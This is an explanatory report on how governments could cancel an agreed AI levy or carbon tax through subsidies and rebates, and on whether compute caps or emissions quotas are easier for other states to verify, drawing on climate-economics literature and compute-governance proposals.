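# Fiscal offsetting of AI levies and the verification of compute caps

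## What a common levy and a common cap ask of governments

An AI levy is a tax on what goes into artificial intelligence or comes out of it, such as chips, computing time, the electricity a data centre uses, or a developer's revenue. A compute cap is an agreed limit on computing power, such as how many AI chips a country may hold or how large a training run may be. A levy is common when several governments agree to charge it at the same rate, and a cap is common when they accept limits of the same kind. One reason for governments to act together is that a government acting alone may drive business to other countries.

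A government can sign an agreement on a common tax, charge the full agreed rate, and still undermine the agreement by returning the money to the same companies by another route. This is called fiscal offsetting, though some economists call it fiscal cushioning or policy substitution. Climate economists warned of it when they discussed a common carbon tax. Whether governments would also offset a levy on AI, and whether a cap on computing power would be harder to undermine, depends partly on economics and partly on what governments can find out about each other.

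### A price or a limit

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who have no part in the decision. Pollution is the standard example. A factory owner compares what a unit of output earns with what it costs the factory, ignores the harm the pollution does to neighbours, and so produces too much.

Suppose a firm can produce up to five units, worth 50, 40, 30, 15 and 10 to the firm, and each unit does 20 of harm to other people. Without regulation, the firm produces all five. It gains 145 and other people lose 100, so society gains 45. But the last two units do more harm than they are worth. The government can charge the firm 20 per unit, and the firm will then stop at three, because the fourth would bring in 15 and cost 20. Or the government can forbid the firm from producing more than three. Either way, the firm's output is worth 120 and does 60 of harm, so society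 gains 60.

In this example the government knows all the numbers, and then it makes no difference to output which remedy it picks. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which is better when the government is unsure of firms' costs. A limit wins if the benefits of control curve more sharply than the costs, so that missing the target by a little does a lot of damage; a price wins if the costs curve more sharply. (Formally, the advantage of a price over a limit is σ²(B″ + C″)/2C″². Here σ² is the variance of the government's error about marginal cost, C″ is how fast marginal cost rises, and B″, a negative number, is how fast marginal benefit changes.)

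Weitzman got this result by setting aside monitoring and enforcement, though a footnote gives an example where they might determine the choice of instrument. Pollution seeping into waterways from an open-pit mine is difficult or impossible to measure, so it is poorly suited to a per-unit tax, but an inspector can fairly easily see whether the mine has adopted the required anti-pollution technology. This footnote is probably more useful than the formula for an agreement between governments that distrust each other.

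People worry that AI imposes costs its developers do not bear. Gordon and Patel write in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that lawmakers in the United States want taxes to address lost jobs, environmental damage, and wider consequences for society and global security. Some of these costs stay near the data centre, but a threat to global security also reaches other countries, which changes what a government has to gain from restraint.

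Suppose that only 2 of the 20 of harm from each unit falls in the firm's own country. Units four and five are together worth 25 to the firm and do 4 of harm there. The government may still sign an agreement to charge 20 per unit, because it wants other governments to charge 20 too. Once it has signed, though, its country would be 21 better off if the firm made those two units. A common levy and a common cap both require the government to give up that 21.

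### The rate in the law and the price a firm pays

The government could get its 21 back by keeping the levy of 20 and paying the firm a rebate of 15 for every unit. The statutory rate, the rate written in law, is still 20, but the effective price is 5. The last two units are worth 15 and 10, both more than 5, so the firm makes all five, as it did before the levy. The levy brings in 100, where without the rebate it would have brought in 60. An outsider who looked only at those receipts, and missed the 75 paid out in rebates, might conclude that the government was unusually diligent in collecting the levy.

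The effective price is the tax on one more unit of the taxed activity, minus exemptions, unpaid tax and subsidies tied to that activity. A subsidy that isn't tied to the activity doesn't lower it: if the government paid the firm 75 however much it produced, a fourth unit would still cost 20 in tax and the firm would still stop at three. The effective price can also fall to 5 without a subsidy, if the tax office collects only a quarter of what firms owe on each unit.

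Actual tax rates often differ from the rates written in law. The US federal corporate income tax rate is 21%, but *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) cites estimates by the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank, that put the effective rate at 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon. These rates are far below 21%, but they are averages over a company's profits, so they do not give the tax on one more dollar of profit or one more chip.

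### Why chips

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data, is the most compute-intensive part of development. People measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common unit for counting AI chips is the H100-equivalent, which rates each chip by its performance relative to an H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. A chip with twice the H100's performance counts as two.

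Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP) if they ran at full speed for 100 days. A compute cap could limit either the number of chips or the FLOP used in a single training run, and inspectors would have to look for different things in each case.

Why tax or cap chips, when AI also depends on data and algorithms? The fullest answer comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, which makes them hard to control, whereas chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues point to four properties:

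- Compute is detectable. Large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that draws a lot of power.
- It is excludable, meaning that someone can keep a particular user from getting the chips.
- It is quantifiable: there are chips and operations to count.
- A small number of companies dominate key steps of the supply chain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, says that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

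These properties of chips would help a tax collector as much as an arms inspector, since both need to find the chips, count them and know who has them. But the properties do not help anyone find a rebate, which is elsewhere in the government's budget.

Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", which seems right when a company cooperates with its own regulator. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more cautious about verification between rival states, which would require hardware and software that detect tampering, and supply chains secure enough to stop anyone smuggling or altering chips on the way to the data centre. The checks could be built into the chips themselves, but expert estimates of what that would take between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

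### Breaking an agreement and defeating it

States use verification to establish whether other parties to an agreement are complying with it. Verification can expose a violation or deter one. It also lets a government that is complying prove it, which matters a lot when its rivals assume it is cheating.

Verification cannot turn lawful behaviour into a violation. Suppose two governments have agreed to charge 20 per unit. One lets its favourite company leave most of the bill unpaid. This is lax collection, and it breaks the agreement. The other collects the full amount but pays its company a legal subsidy of 15 per unit. If the agreement covers only the tax rate, the second government has complied with it while defeating its purpose, and inspectors who found the subsidy would have no violation to report.

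Negotiators could close this gap by writing the effective price into the agreement, so that a rebate counts as a breach. But the tighter agreement would require more verification, because someone would have to measure the effective price by going through another country's subsidies and exemptions and deciding which are tied to the taxed activity.

A cap has the same two weak points. A country can break it by hiding a warehouse of chips. It can also stay under the limit and learn to get more out of each chip, in which case its AI may advance almost as fast as before.

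### Where things stand in December 2026

At least one levy of this kind is in force. Since July 1, 2026, the US state of Virginia has charged data-centre operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity. The tax applies whether or not a data centre runs AI, and it expires on June 30, 2028, according to Wingfield's *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026).

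Virginia also shows how much the details of a tax affect the effective price. The state refunds whatever it collects above $600 million a year, according to Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax* (2026). At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the industry reaches that ceiling at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours, and operators as a group pay no tax on electricity beyond that. Legislators also kept a sales tax exemption for data-centre equipment. Kiplinger puts its cost at $1.6 billion in the last fiscal year, more than two and a half times the most the new tax can raise in a year.

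The exemption makes servers cheaper but does not change the price of a kilowatt-hour, so whether it offsets the levy depends on whether the activity in question is using electricity or building data centres. Virginia has no agreement with anyone to break. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Virginia legislature approves tax on data center electricity consumption*, takes the refund as a sign that the state wanted to balance its budget, not discourage construction.

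Elsewhere there are mostly proposals, and they are national. Members of Congress have proposed a tax on AI tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and an excise tax on data centres, and an Australian politician wants a 5% levy on AI data centres. Senator Ron Wyden, who wrote the excise tax plan, would also remove the investment incentives that data centres now receive, according to his white paper on the Senate Finance Committee's website (2026). By Ramzanali's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks of all kinds in 2025. President Trump signed another measure into law on December 3, but it makes large computing customers pay the grid costs assigned to them and is not a tax on AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs*, 2026).

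An international levy is much further off. *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age* (Mann, 2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund says tax systems must adapt to AI but proposes no AI tax. Governments are negotiating a UN convention on tax cooperation, and *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) describes a protocol to it on cross-border services, including digital ones. The protocol might one day change which country can tax an AI company's foreign sales, but it would not by itself set a common price on AI.

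Compute caps are also only proposals. Some governments limit other countries' compute through export controls on AI chips, but they impose these controls unilaterally, and no country has agreed to be bound. Calls for a mutual limit have grown. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies asked for an international framework that could deliberately slow the most advanced AI development (Hsiao, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, 2026). In September, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that America had to stay ahead of China. The executive who had proposed pacing development conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable (Hsiao, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, 2026).

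Nobody has yet observed a government cheating on a common AI levy or a common compute cap, so the evidence has to come from theory and from agreements about other things. That evidence bears on whether governments that agreed to a common levy would offset it by subsidising their own AI companies, and on whether physical quantities, such as chips and data centres, are easier to check than an effective price.

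## How a subsidy cancels a carbon tax

Under a carbon tax, whoever burns coal, oil or gas pays for each ton of carbon dioxide released. A ton does the same damage to the climate wherever it comes from, and much of that damage falls on other countries. A government deciding alone would therefore tax a ton only for the harm it does at home. Under a common carbon tax, the government is supposed to charge for the harm abroad as well.

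Economists turned to an international carbon tax partly because they disliked the usual alternative, in which every country cuts its emissions by the same percentage. Hoel (1991), in *Efficient International Agreements for Reducing Emissions of CO2*, objected that such agreements are generally inefficient, and that equal cuts would spread the costs very differently from the benefits, so many countries would stay out. He turned instead to an international tax or tradeable quotas. But according to Copeland (2023), in *Trade, Policy Substitution, and International Carbon Tax Agreements*, Hoel was also the first to point out that a government could offset an agreed carbon tax by subsidising the industries the tax hurt.

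### A decade of warnings

Hoel soon concluded that this would undermine any carbon tax that national governments ran themselves, and in 1992 he modelled a tax that an international agency would charge to countries. *Harmonization of carbon taxes in international climate agreements* (Hoel 1993) lists several practical difficulties with making domestic taxes equal. One arises even if every government is honest. Governments already tax fuel at different rates to raise money, pay for roads or reduce smog, so if they all add the same carbon tax, the price of burning a ton of carbon still differs from country to country.

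Stavins (1997), in *Policy Instruments for Climate Change*, argued that negotiators would have to agree on both the carbon tax and how heavily each country already taxed fuel, and he thought they would struggle to find estimates that everybody accepted. He added that a government can offset a carbon tax by taxing substitutes for fuel or subsidising things that people use with it. Examples would be a tax on wind turbines or cheap loans for trucks. Stavins doubted that governments would accept an agreement that forbade all such policies, and he saw some likelihood that a tax agreement would fail, either before or after it was adopted.

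The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, who preferred quotas to taxes, named the practice fiscal cushioning in 1999. A year earlier, he had argued that nobody can force a country to sign a treaty, so the treaty has to leave each signatory better off, and that side payments to the losers are hard to negotiate. This helps explain the cushioning, since a government that gets no compensation from abroad can still compensate its own firms.

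In *The Collapse of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), in a passage reproduced on the web page *Compliance*, David Victor predicted that governments would adopt "less visible compensatory policies" for the firms that the tax would hurt most, those that use a lot of energy or export a lot. He thought the resulting "goulash" of old distortions, new taxes and political patches could also damage the economy of the country that adopted it. By then, the point that governments could offset a carbon tax was standard. *Other Policies and Instruments*, part of a 2001 assessment by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, states that a common tax gives a common price only if all countries refrain from offsetting it with subsidies or regulations.

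### Ways to give the money back

If a government has agreed to a carbon tax of 50 per ton but wants its firms to face a price of 10, it can reduce what they effectively pay in several ways.

| Channel | What the government does | What one more ton then costs a firm | Does it break an agreement on the tax rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production subsidy | Pays 40 for each unit of output, where each unit emits a ton | 10 | No |
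| Cut in another energy tax | Abolishes an older fuel tax worth 40 per ton | 50 in carbon tax, but only 10 more than before the agreement | No |
| Exemption | Leaves four-fifths of each ton untaxed | 10 | Only if the agreement says which emissions count |
| Compensation payment | Pays firms 40 for each ton they emit | 10 | No |
| Lax collection | Collects a fifth of what firms owe | 10 | Yes |

An exemption cancels a carbon tax only if it covers the next ton emitted. If the government exempts a steelworks' first 1,000 tons and the steelworks emits 3,000, the next ton still costs 50. Like a fixed payment, this exemption costs the treasury money without cancelling the tax, although it may keep open a plant that would otherwise have closed. An exemption for the whole steel industry does cancel the tax there, because the next ton then costs nothing.

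Exemptions and weak collection are common even where no treaty is at stake. The Tax Foundation, a US think tank, rated existing carbon taxes on a scale where 1 is a perfectly designed and enforced tax. The average was 0.29, and Japan, Luxembourg and British Columbia scored highest, at around 0.6 or above. A low score isn't necessarily evidence of cheating, because a country may tax carbon in some sectors and use a permit market for others, which lowers the tax's score. But the low average does show how little you can tell from a statutory rate about how much of a country's carbon the tax reaches.

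Cuts in other energy taxes can be large enough to outweigh a carbon tax. *Interactions between carbon taxation and mainstream taxes* (2024), a paper from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), discusses the net effective carbon rate, which adds up carbon taxes, permit prices and fuel taxes and subtracts fossil fuel subsidies. In 2022 eight countries had higher carbon tax rates and permits had become more expensive in several large markets. The paper still forecast a fall in the average rate in real terms, because so many governments had cut fuel taxes or capped fuel prices, and because of inflation. It forecast a bigger fall in road transport than in electricity or industry. Those governments were mostly protecting people from high energy prices, and had no common carbon tax to offset. But a government that wanted to offset one could use the same measures and give the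 same reason.

Thalmann points out in *Global environmental taxes* that a government can be right to lower its old fuel taxes when a carbon tax comes in. Suppose a fuel tax of 30 per ton covers the damage from smog. The carbon tax reduces traffic, so each additional car adds less to the smog, and the right fuel tax is now perhaps 25. A cut of 5 is then justified, but a cut of 30 gives back more than half of a carbon tax of 50. Thalmann considers it extremely hard to tell the justified cut from free-riding.

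In 2012, the economist Jean Tirole wrote that someone must verify both that governments collect the carbon tax and that they do not offset it.

### What the government gains

These authors had mostly described what governments could do. Working out whether a government would gain from doing it, and how far it would go, requires a model, and Copeland found few of them. His own model has two countries, each with three polluting industries: one that competes with imports, one that exports and one that sells only at home. Every ton of carbon does the same damage, and each government tries to make its own residents as well off as possible.

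With no agreement, each government taxes carbon at the level of the damage inside its borders. The ideal agreement sets the tax at the level of the damage to everyone and allows no tariffs or subsidies. Copeland then considers a binding, enforced agreement that covers tariffs and the carbon tax but not subsidies. He argues against simply banning subsidies as well, because governments have so many domestic policies that a ban on some would push them towards others, and a ban on all of them is neither feasible nor desirable.

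Call the agreed tax t, and call the damage that a ton does inside the country g. Emissions are z, output is x, and s is a subsidy for each unit of output. For a good that the country does not trade, a slightly higher subsidy changes national welfare V by

dV/ds = (t − g)(dz/ds) − s(dx/ds)

The term (t − g)(dz/ds) is the gain. Firms emit until one more ton is worth only t to them, and that ton does g of damage at home. The tax is no loss to the country because firms pay it to the country's government. Each extra ton therefore leaves the country better off by t − g.

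The term s(dx/ds) is the cost. A subsidy of s leads firms to make goods that cost them s more, tax included, than buyers will pay, and the country loses the difference on each extra unit. Before any subsidy is introduced, s is zero, so this cost is also zero. The remaining term, (t − g)(dz/ds), is positive whenever the agreed tax is higher than the damage at home, and the country then gains from introducing a small subsidy.

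The government should keep raising the subsidy until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

s = (t − g)(dz/ds)/(dx/ds)

Suppose a ton of emissions does 10 of damage at home and 40 elsewhere, the agreed tax is 50, and every unit of output emits one ton. Then dz/ds equals dx/ds, the best subsidy is 40, and the net tax falls to 10, which is the tax the government would have chosen without the agreement. The government doesn't push the net tax below 10 because it still cares about the damage to its own residents.

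Suppose the first ton of emissions is worth 100 to the industry and each further ton is worth 1 less. The industry emits 50 tons at a price of 50 and 90 tons at a price of 10. The 40 extra tons are worth an average of 30 each to the industry and each cause 10 of damage at home, so the country gains 800. They also each cause 40 of damage abroad, so the rest of the world loses 1,600.

Suppose there are five such countries and each bears 10 of the damage from every ton, whoever emits it. If all five subsidise, each gains 800 from its own subsidy and loses 1,600 from the other four. Every country is then 800 worse off than if none had subsidised, but no country gains by stopping alone.

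Copeland notes that the problem arises however much weight a government gives to special interests, and the model assumes no corruption or capture by lobbyists. This makes the argument more worrying than Victor's version, because replacing bad politicians with ones who serve their own country's public would not solve the problem.

But the model understates the cost of subsidies. In the example, the government collects 4,500 in carbon tax and pays out 3,600 in subsidies, so it keeps 900 when it could have kept 2,500. Copeland assumes that leftover revenue goes back to residents as lump sums, so a smaller surplus costs the economy nothing in itself. In practice, a government that gives up revenue has to raise other taxes, which discourage work and investment. If each dollar of lost revenue cost the economy an extra 20 cents, the best subsidy in the example would fall from 40 to about 29, and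 the effective price would be about 21. A tight budget makes subsidies less tempting, but it would have to be extremely tight to remove the temptation.

Copeland's government also assumes that other governments won't change their policies in response to its own. If it expected them to find out and follow suit, it might hold back, since the subsidy war in the five-country example leaves everyone poorer. This is reassuring only to the extent that the others would find out. There is some evidence that governments give in to such temptations. Copeland cites two studies, by Kishore Gawande and by Nuno Limão and Patricia Tovar, which found that governments bound by trade agreements had partly replaced their tariffs with other policies.

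### Cleaner production survives

In the example, every unit of output emits one ton, so firms can emit less only by producing less. Real firms can often also cut emissions by changing how they produce, and a subsidy for output doesn't undo those cuts.

Suppose a factory emits one ton per unit of output and can halve that with equipment that costs 15 per unit. Under a carbon tax of 50 per ton, each unit costs the factory 50 in tax without the equipment, or 40 with it (15 for the equipment and 25 in tax), so the factory buys it. If the government then pays the factory 40 for every unit it makes, with or without the equipment, using the equipment is still 10 cheaper, so the factory keeps it.

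A rebate of 40 for every ton emitted would instead reduce the net tax on a dirty unit to 10. A clean unit would cost 5 in tax plus 15 for equipment, so the factory would not buy the equipment.

The government would prefer that outcome, because the equipment costs 15 and spares the country only 5 of damage, though it spares the world 25. But with only an output subsidy, the government can't get rid of the equipment and can only encourage the factory to produce more. The formula also gives a smaller subsidy in this case. Each extra unit of output now adds half a ton of emissions, so the best subsidy is half of 40, or 20. The factory pays 25 in carbon tax per unit and gets 20 back, leaving a net tax of 5, which equals the damage that half a ton does at home.

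An output subsidy therefore cancels less of a carbon tax's effect when more of the emissions reduction was going to come from cleaner methods. If most of it was, the subsidy does limited harm. To undo the reduction from cleaner methods too, a government needs a subsidy tied more closely to emissions, such as one for fuel, which looks much more like a refund of the tax.

### Importers, exporters and small countries

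Trade changes the incentive, because a subsidy can move world prices. In an industry that competes with imports, a subsidy raises home production, so the country needs fewer imports. The world price then falls, and the country pays less for what it still buys abroad. Foreign producers also cut back and emit less, which spares the country some climate damage. The country still gains t − g from each extra ton at home, so all three effects favour a subsidy.

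The result is less clear for an exporting industry. Each extra ton still brings in t − g, and foreign rivals still cut back. But the subsidy lowers the price of the country's exports, so part of the money goes to foreign customers. If this loss is large, the country is better off without the subsidy.

That is hard to reconcile with Victor's prediction that exporters would be among the main beneficiaries. Victor may still be right, since exporters compete with firms in countries that may not charge the tax at all, which gives them a strong case to put to ministers. But then the exporters' influence explains the subsidy, and the country as a whole might be paying for it. Where the industry competes with imports or sells only at home, the national interest is enough to explain the subsidy.

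A country too small to affect world prices neither gains nor loses through changes in them, so only the term (t − g)(dz/ds) remains, and it is positive in every industry. Such a country therefore has a reason to use subsidies to evade a carbon tax, as does every other country. The smaller the country, the less of the damage from its own emissions it is likely to bear, and the wider the gap between t and g. A small country has no such reason to evade a deal on tariffs in Copeland's model, because it prefers free trade anyway if it wants to maximise its own welfare.

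### A tax above the damage

Negotiators could anticipate these subsidies and set a higher tax to compensate. Copeland calculates how high the tax should be if negotiators know that each government will choose its own subsidy afterwards. To keep trade out of the calculation, he lets governments subsidise only the good they don't trade. He also allows a lump-sum payment between the countries, so that they can share the costs without distorting the tax rates.

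Write h for the damage that a ton does in other countries. The tax should then be

t = g + h/(1 − k)

where k measures how well the subsidy substitutes for a cut in the tax. To get k, take the emissions that the subsidy adds with each extra unit of output, and multiply by the output that the tax removes with each ton of emissions. If the subsidy adds one ton per unit, and the tax removes only half a unit per ton because cleaner methods do the rest, k is 0.5.

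With g at 10 and h at 40, the tax would be 50, equal to the total damage, if governments could not subsidise. At a k of 0.5 it rises to 90, and at 0.8 to 210. The damage is the same in all three cases, but the negotiators set a higher tax because they expect the government to cancel part of it with subsidies.

The rates should also differ between countries, because countries differ in k and in their share of the damage. A country's k depends on its technology, resources and tastes, which affect how strongly its government will respond. To see the effect of damage shares, suppose there are two countries, and emissions from either do damage of 10 in the first and 40 in the second. If k is 0.5 in both, the tax should be 10 + 40/0.5, or 90, in the first country and 40 + 10/0.5, or 60, in the second. The first country needs the higher tax because it suffers less from its own emissions and so has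 a stronger incentive to subsidise them.

It is hard to imagine countries agreeing to this remedy. The IPCC already thought it difficult to get agreement on minimum tax rates high enough to matter. Here one country would have to accept a rate 50 percent higher than its neighbour's because everyone expects it to get around the agreement legally. The remedy is also wasteful. At a tax of 90, firms will spend up to 90 to avoid a ton that does only 50 of damage, because the output subsidy does not reduce the tax they save by emitting less. Different rates for different countries also give up the main attraction of a common carbon tax, which is that every polluter in the world faces the same price, so emissions are cut wherever that is cheapest.

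When emissions are strictly proportional to output, k is 1 and the formula breaks down because it divides by zero. The first example shows why. The government raises the subsidy by whatever amount the negotiators add to the tax. If they set the tax at 500, the government's best subsidy is 490 and the effective price is still 10. No tax rate works in such an industry, so the agreement achieves only what the governments would have done on their own.

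### Why an enforced quota escapes

Suppose instead that the agreement limits the country to 50 tons, which is what the industry would emit at a price of 50. The government auctions 50 permits, and without a subsidy they sell for 50 each. If the government again pays the industry 40 for every unit of output, each permit is worth 40 more to its holder, so the price rises to 90. The industry still emits 50 tons, because there are still only 50 permits. The government pays out 2,000 in subsidies and collects an extra 2,000 at the auction.

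The government can still favour one industry over another, for example by subsidising steel and letting cement shrink. But as Copeland explains, it must then pair any policy that raises emissions in one place with another that lowers them elsewhere, so the total stays the same. Because the agreement limits the tons emitted, nobody has to list the forbidden subsidies in advance or work out which fuel tax cuts were justified.

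All of this assumes that the government enforces the quota. Copeland states this assumption and makes the same one about the tax. If governments might not enforce these policies, the quota loses part of its advantage. The 40 extra tons are worth 800 to the country whether it gets them by subsidising output under a tax or by under-reporting emissions under a quota, so the quota removes the legal way to get them without reducing the incentive.

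Jon Hovi and Bjart Holtsmark, whom *Compliance* quotes, think enforcement matters even more for quotas than for taxes. If countries can trade permits and a few sell more than they are entitled to, the buyers can keep polluting within the rules, and the whole limit may fail. A country that cheats on a carbon tax does not allow others to pollute more, so the tax has some effect as long as at least one country charges it.

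William Nordhaus argued in *A Question of Balance* (2008) that a government has a reason to pursue companies that evade a tax, because it loses the revenue. But if a company evades an emissions limit, both the company and its government can gain at the expense of the rest of the world. This argument is fair for governments that want revenue, but weaker for those that would rather have the output, like the government in the example, which willingly gave up 1,600 in revenue for an extra 40 tons.

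The case for quotas therefore depends heavily on how likely each kind of cheating is to be detected. Moritz Rohling and Markus Ohndorf modelled the choice between taxes and quotas in 2012 and found that offsetting makes quotas more attractive. But according to Copeland, they represented offsetting by assuming that a government is less likely to be caught breaking a tax agreement than breaking a quota.

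## Whether outsiders can detect a cancelled carbon tax

Rohling and Ohndorf (2012) argue in *Prices vs. Quantities with fiscal cushioning* that the risk of offsetting can make a limit on emissions better than a tax, however steeply costs and benefits rise. In Weitzman's formula, the choice depends only on how steeply they rise. With offsetting, it also depends on the benefit of preventing one more ton of emissions and on how uncertain the government is about costs. Roughly, a tax that governments partly cancel allows extra emissions every year, which matters more when each ton does more damage. Any advantage a tax has in Weitzman's formula comes from handling unexpected costs better, so it shrinks as costs become more predictable.

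Rohling and Ohndorf's calculations with climate data suggest that limits may well work better than taxes. But as Copeland noted, this result depends on taxes being enforced more weakly than limits. An earlier version of the paper, also called *Prices vs. Quantities with Fiscal Cushioning*, assumes that they are. Economists have disagreed about this assumption since the 1990s, and much of the disagreement is about what an outsider could find out.

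### Opening the books

The economist Richard Cooper proposed in 2004 that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) do the checking. In the passage that *Compliance* quotes, he points out that nearly every country is a member and that IMF staff already review each member's fiscal policies every year. They could focus especially on carbon tax revenue, inspecting the revenue books and questioning tax officials. Cooper admitted that a determined government could still cheat, but he thought this was true of any agreement on emissions and that many officials would have to conspire.

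This argument is good for lax collection but much weaker for subsidies. A tax office that collects 25 and reports 100 has to keep false books, and someone may eventually disclose this. But if a parliament publicly votes money for steelworks, tax officials can answer every question truthfully and show inspectors accurate books.

*Cap-and-Trade or Carbon Taxes?* (Hovi and Holtsmark, 2005) quotes two examples William Nordhaus gave in 2001 of how a country could offset a carbon tax. Germany might charge a carbon tax of $50, which would fall mainly on coal, while raising its coal subsidies or cutting its gasoline tax. Canada might charge $10 while cutting its gasoline tax and provincial timber fees. Someone would have to calculate how much of the carbon tax remained after these changes.

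Nordhaus suggested that inspectors first list every tax and subsidy that affects energy, which he considered fairly straightforward. The IMF's regular consultations would help, and environmental groups could report hidden subsidies. The inspectors would then combine the list into a single figure, which he thought was harder. They would need rules for converting energy taxes into their carbon equivalent. He advised them, if possible, to leave out substitution (people switching between fuels and products when prices change), because estimates of it depend on assumptions that governments would dispute.

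The advice is practical, but a calculation that leaves out substitution would miss some offsets. A tax on wind turbines, the kind of case Stavins worried about, offsets a carbon tax entirely through substitution.

By 2008 Nordhaus was citing the World Trade Organization (WTO) as a model. Technical experts would calculate effective taxes under guidelines developed case by case through quasi-legal procedures. *Compliance* argues that large government transfers are hard to keep secret, and that anyone can look up the price of gasoline or wholesale electricity and work out the tax from it.

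Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft, in *Symposium on International Climate Negotiations*, also rely on prices that are visible at gas stations and in heating and electricity bills. Under their proposed agreement, a country that refused to cooperate with inspectors would face the same sanctions as one that had missed its price. Poor countries would have to open their national accounts to receive money from a climate fund. They add that inspectors can check a price every year, and a country that falls short can catch up by raising its charge, whereas a government can leave a distant emissions target to its successors.

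A high price at the pump shows that a government taxes fuel, but not what it pays the companies that burn it. Low corruption is a reason to believe a country's revenue figures, but not to expect that it pays no subsidies. *Compliance* predicts little cheating in the least corrupt countries, such as those of Western Europe, but the government in Copeland's model subsidises polluters without being corrupt.

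### Telling an offset from an ordinary policy

Stuart Eizenstat, who led the American delegation at the Kyoto climate talks, was more pessimistic. As Hovi and Holtsmark report, he argued in 1998 that a country could charge a new carbon tax, appear to keep its old energy taxes, and undo the effect with rebates on other taxes or more money for highways. Telling permitted policies from prohibited ones might then require extensive international scrutiny of domestic tax decisions. Highway budgets are public, but a government can have many reasons for building a highway, so the spending alone doesn't show that it was meant to offset the tax.

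*Negotiating Effective Institutions Against Climate Change* (Gollier and Tirole, 2015) describes two ways a government might fail to keep its word on a carbon price. One is to enforce the price laxly, by overlooking some polluters or underestimating their emissions. Gollier and Tirole expect lax enforcement even if enforcement costs nothing, because most of the benefits go to foreigners. They compare it with Greece during its debt crisis, which made very little progress against tax evasion even though its creditors had officials in the country and could threaten to stop lending.

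The comparison with Greece is a warning about weak enforcement more than about poor detection. Greece's creditors knew that people weren't paying, but that didn't get the tax collected. Inspectors of a carbon tax would have less to threaten a country with than those creditors did, and the country would gain little from complying.

Gollier and Tirole suggest that a government might also cancel out the tax with compensating transfers, "presumably" in an opaque way so that other countries don't notice. They give no evidence that such transfers would stay hidden, nor does *Compliance* show that they would be discovered. Both sides probably overstate the importance of secrecy. Governments cut fuel taxes openly in 2022 because they wanted to impress voters. A government that wants to help its steelworks can do so just as openly and call it regional aid.

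Existing fuel taxes cause a similar problem, because it is unclear how much of the difference in fuel prices between countries should count as a price on carbon. Gollier and Tirole report that a litre of gasoline cost 2 cents in Venezuela, 97 cents in the United States and 209 cents in Belgium.

Cramton and colleagues describe two accounting rules that don't require inspectors to determine a tax's purpose. The first counts every charge on fossil fuel. The second subtracts the fuel taxes a country had in a base year, such as 2015, and counts only the rest. Suppose the agreed price is 50 per ton and a country already taxes fuel at 40. If every charge counts, the country only has to add 10. Under the base-year rule, its taxes have to total 90, and if it replaces its old tax with a carbon tax of 50, only 10 counts. The base-year rule therefore reveals one of the main ways to offset a carbon tax,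 but Cramton and colleagues prefer to count every charge for pragmatic reasons.

Gollier and Tirole object that counting everything makes all countries put the same value on clean air and uncongested roads. They also foresee arguments over policies that have no explicit price, such as building standards and tree planting. Somebody would have to work out an equivalent carbon price for each policy in each country. A building standard saves different amounts in different climates, and a new forest in the far north can even warm the planet, because its dark trees cover bright snow.

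### Counting the carbon

Tirole argued in 2012, in another passage that *Compliance* quotes, that verification is easier when countries agree on quantities, because it only requires measuring a country's overall emissions, "a very reasonable task". Gollier and Tirole explain that the amount of each fuel a country burns is what it extracts and imports, minus what it exports and adds to its stocks. A country that mines 60 million tons of coal, imports 30 million, exports 10 million and stores 5 million has burned 75 million. Its emissions from coal can then be calculated from that amount and the coal's carbon content.

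If the government has subsidised steel and the steelworks burn more coal, the extra coal is included in the country's total coal use whether the subsidy was open or hidden. Nobody has to visit a power station or read a budget to detect it.

A count of emissions is only as reliable as the figures for extraction and trade. Cramton and colleagues note that India has over 500 coal mines and China over 18,000, and they worry that officials could monitor them badly or distort the results on purpose. Measuring a carbon price doesn't avoid this problem, because they define a country's price as its carbon revenue divided by its emissions. That requires the same count of emissions, plus a count of revenue.

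*Global Carbon Pricing* (Cramton, MacKay and colleagues, 2017) has contributions from most of the economists in this dispute. In it, Gollier and Tirole favour an international system of tradeable permits for monitoring reasons, while all the others prefer a minimum price. This doesn't show that most of them think a price is easier to check, since several prefer it largely because they think governments could agree on one number more easily than on a separate limit for every country.

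It is hard to tell from a country's emissions whether its government has cancelled its carbon tax. An example from Cramton and colleagues shows why, though they use it to make a different point. A country expects to emit 100 million tons without any policy, and 90 million at a carbon price of $20. Its economy then grows faster than expected, and it emits 99 million tons with the price, when it would have emitted 110 million without it. Now imagine a second country that would have emitted 100 million tons without a tax. It charges the $20, returns all of it to the polluters, and emits 100 million. The two countries' emissions differ by only 1 percent. To tell which one had cancelled its tax, an inspector would have to know what each would have emitted without the tax.

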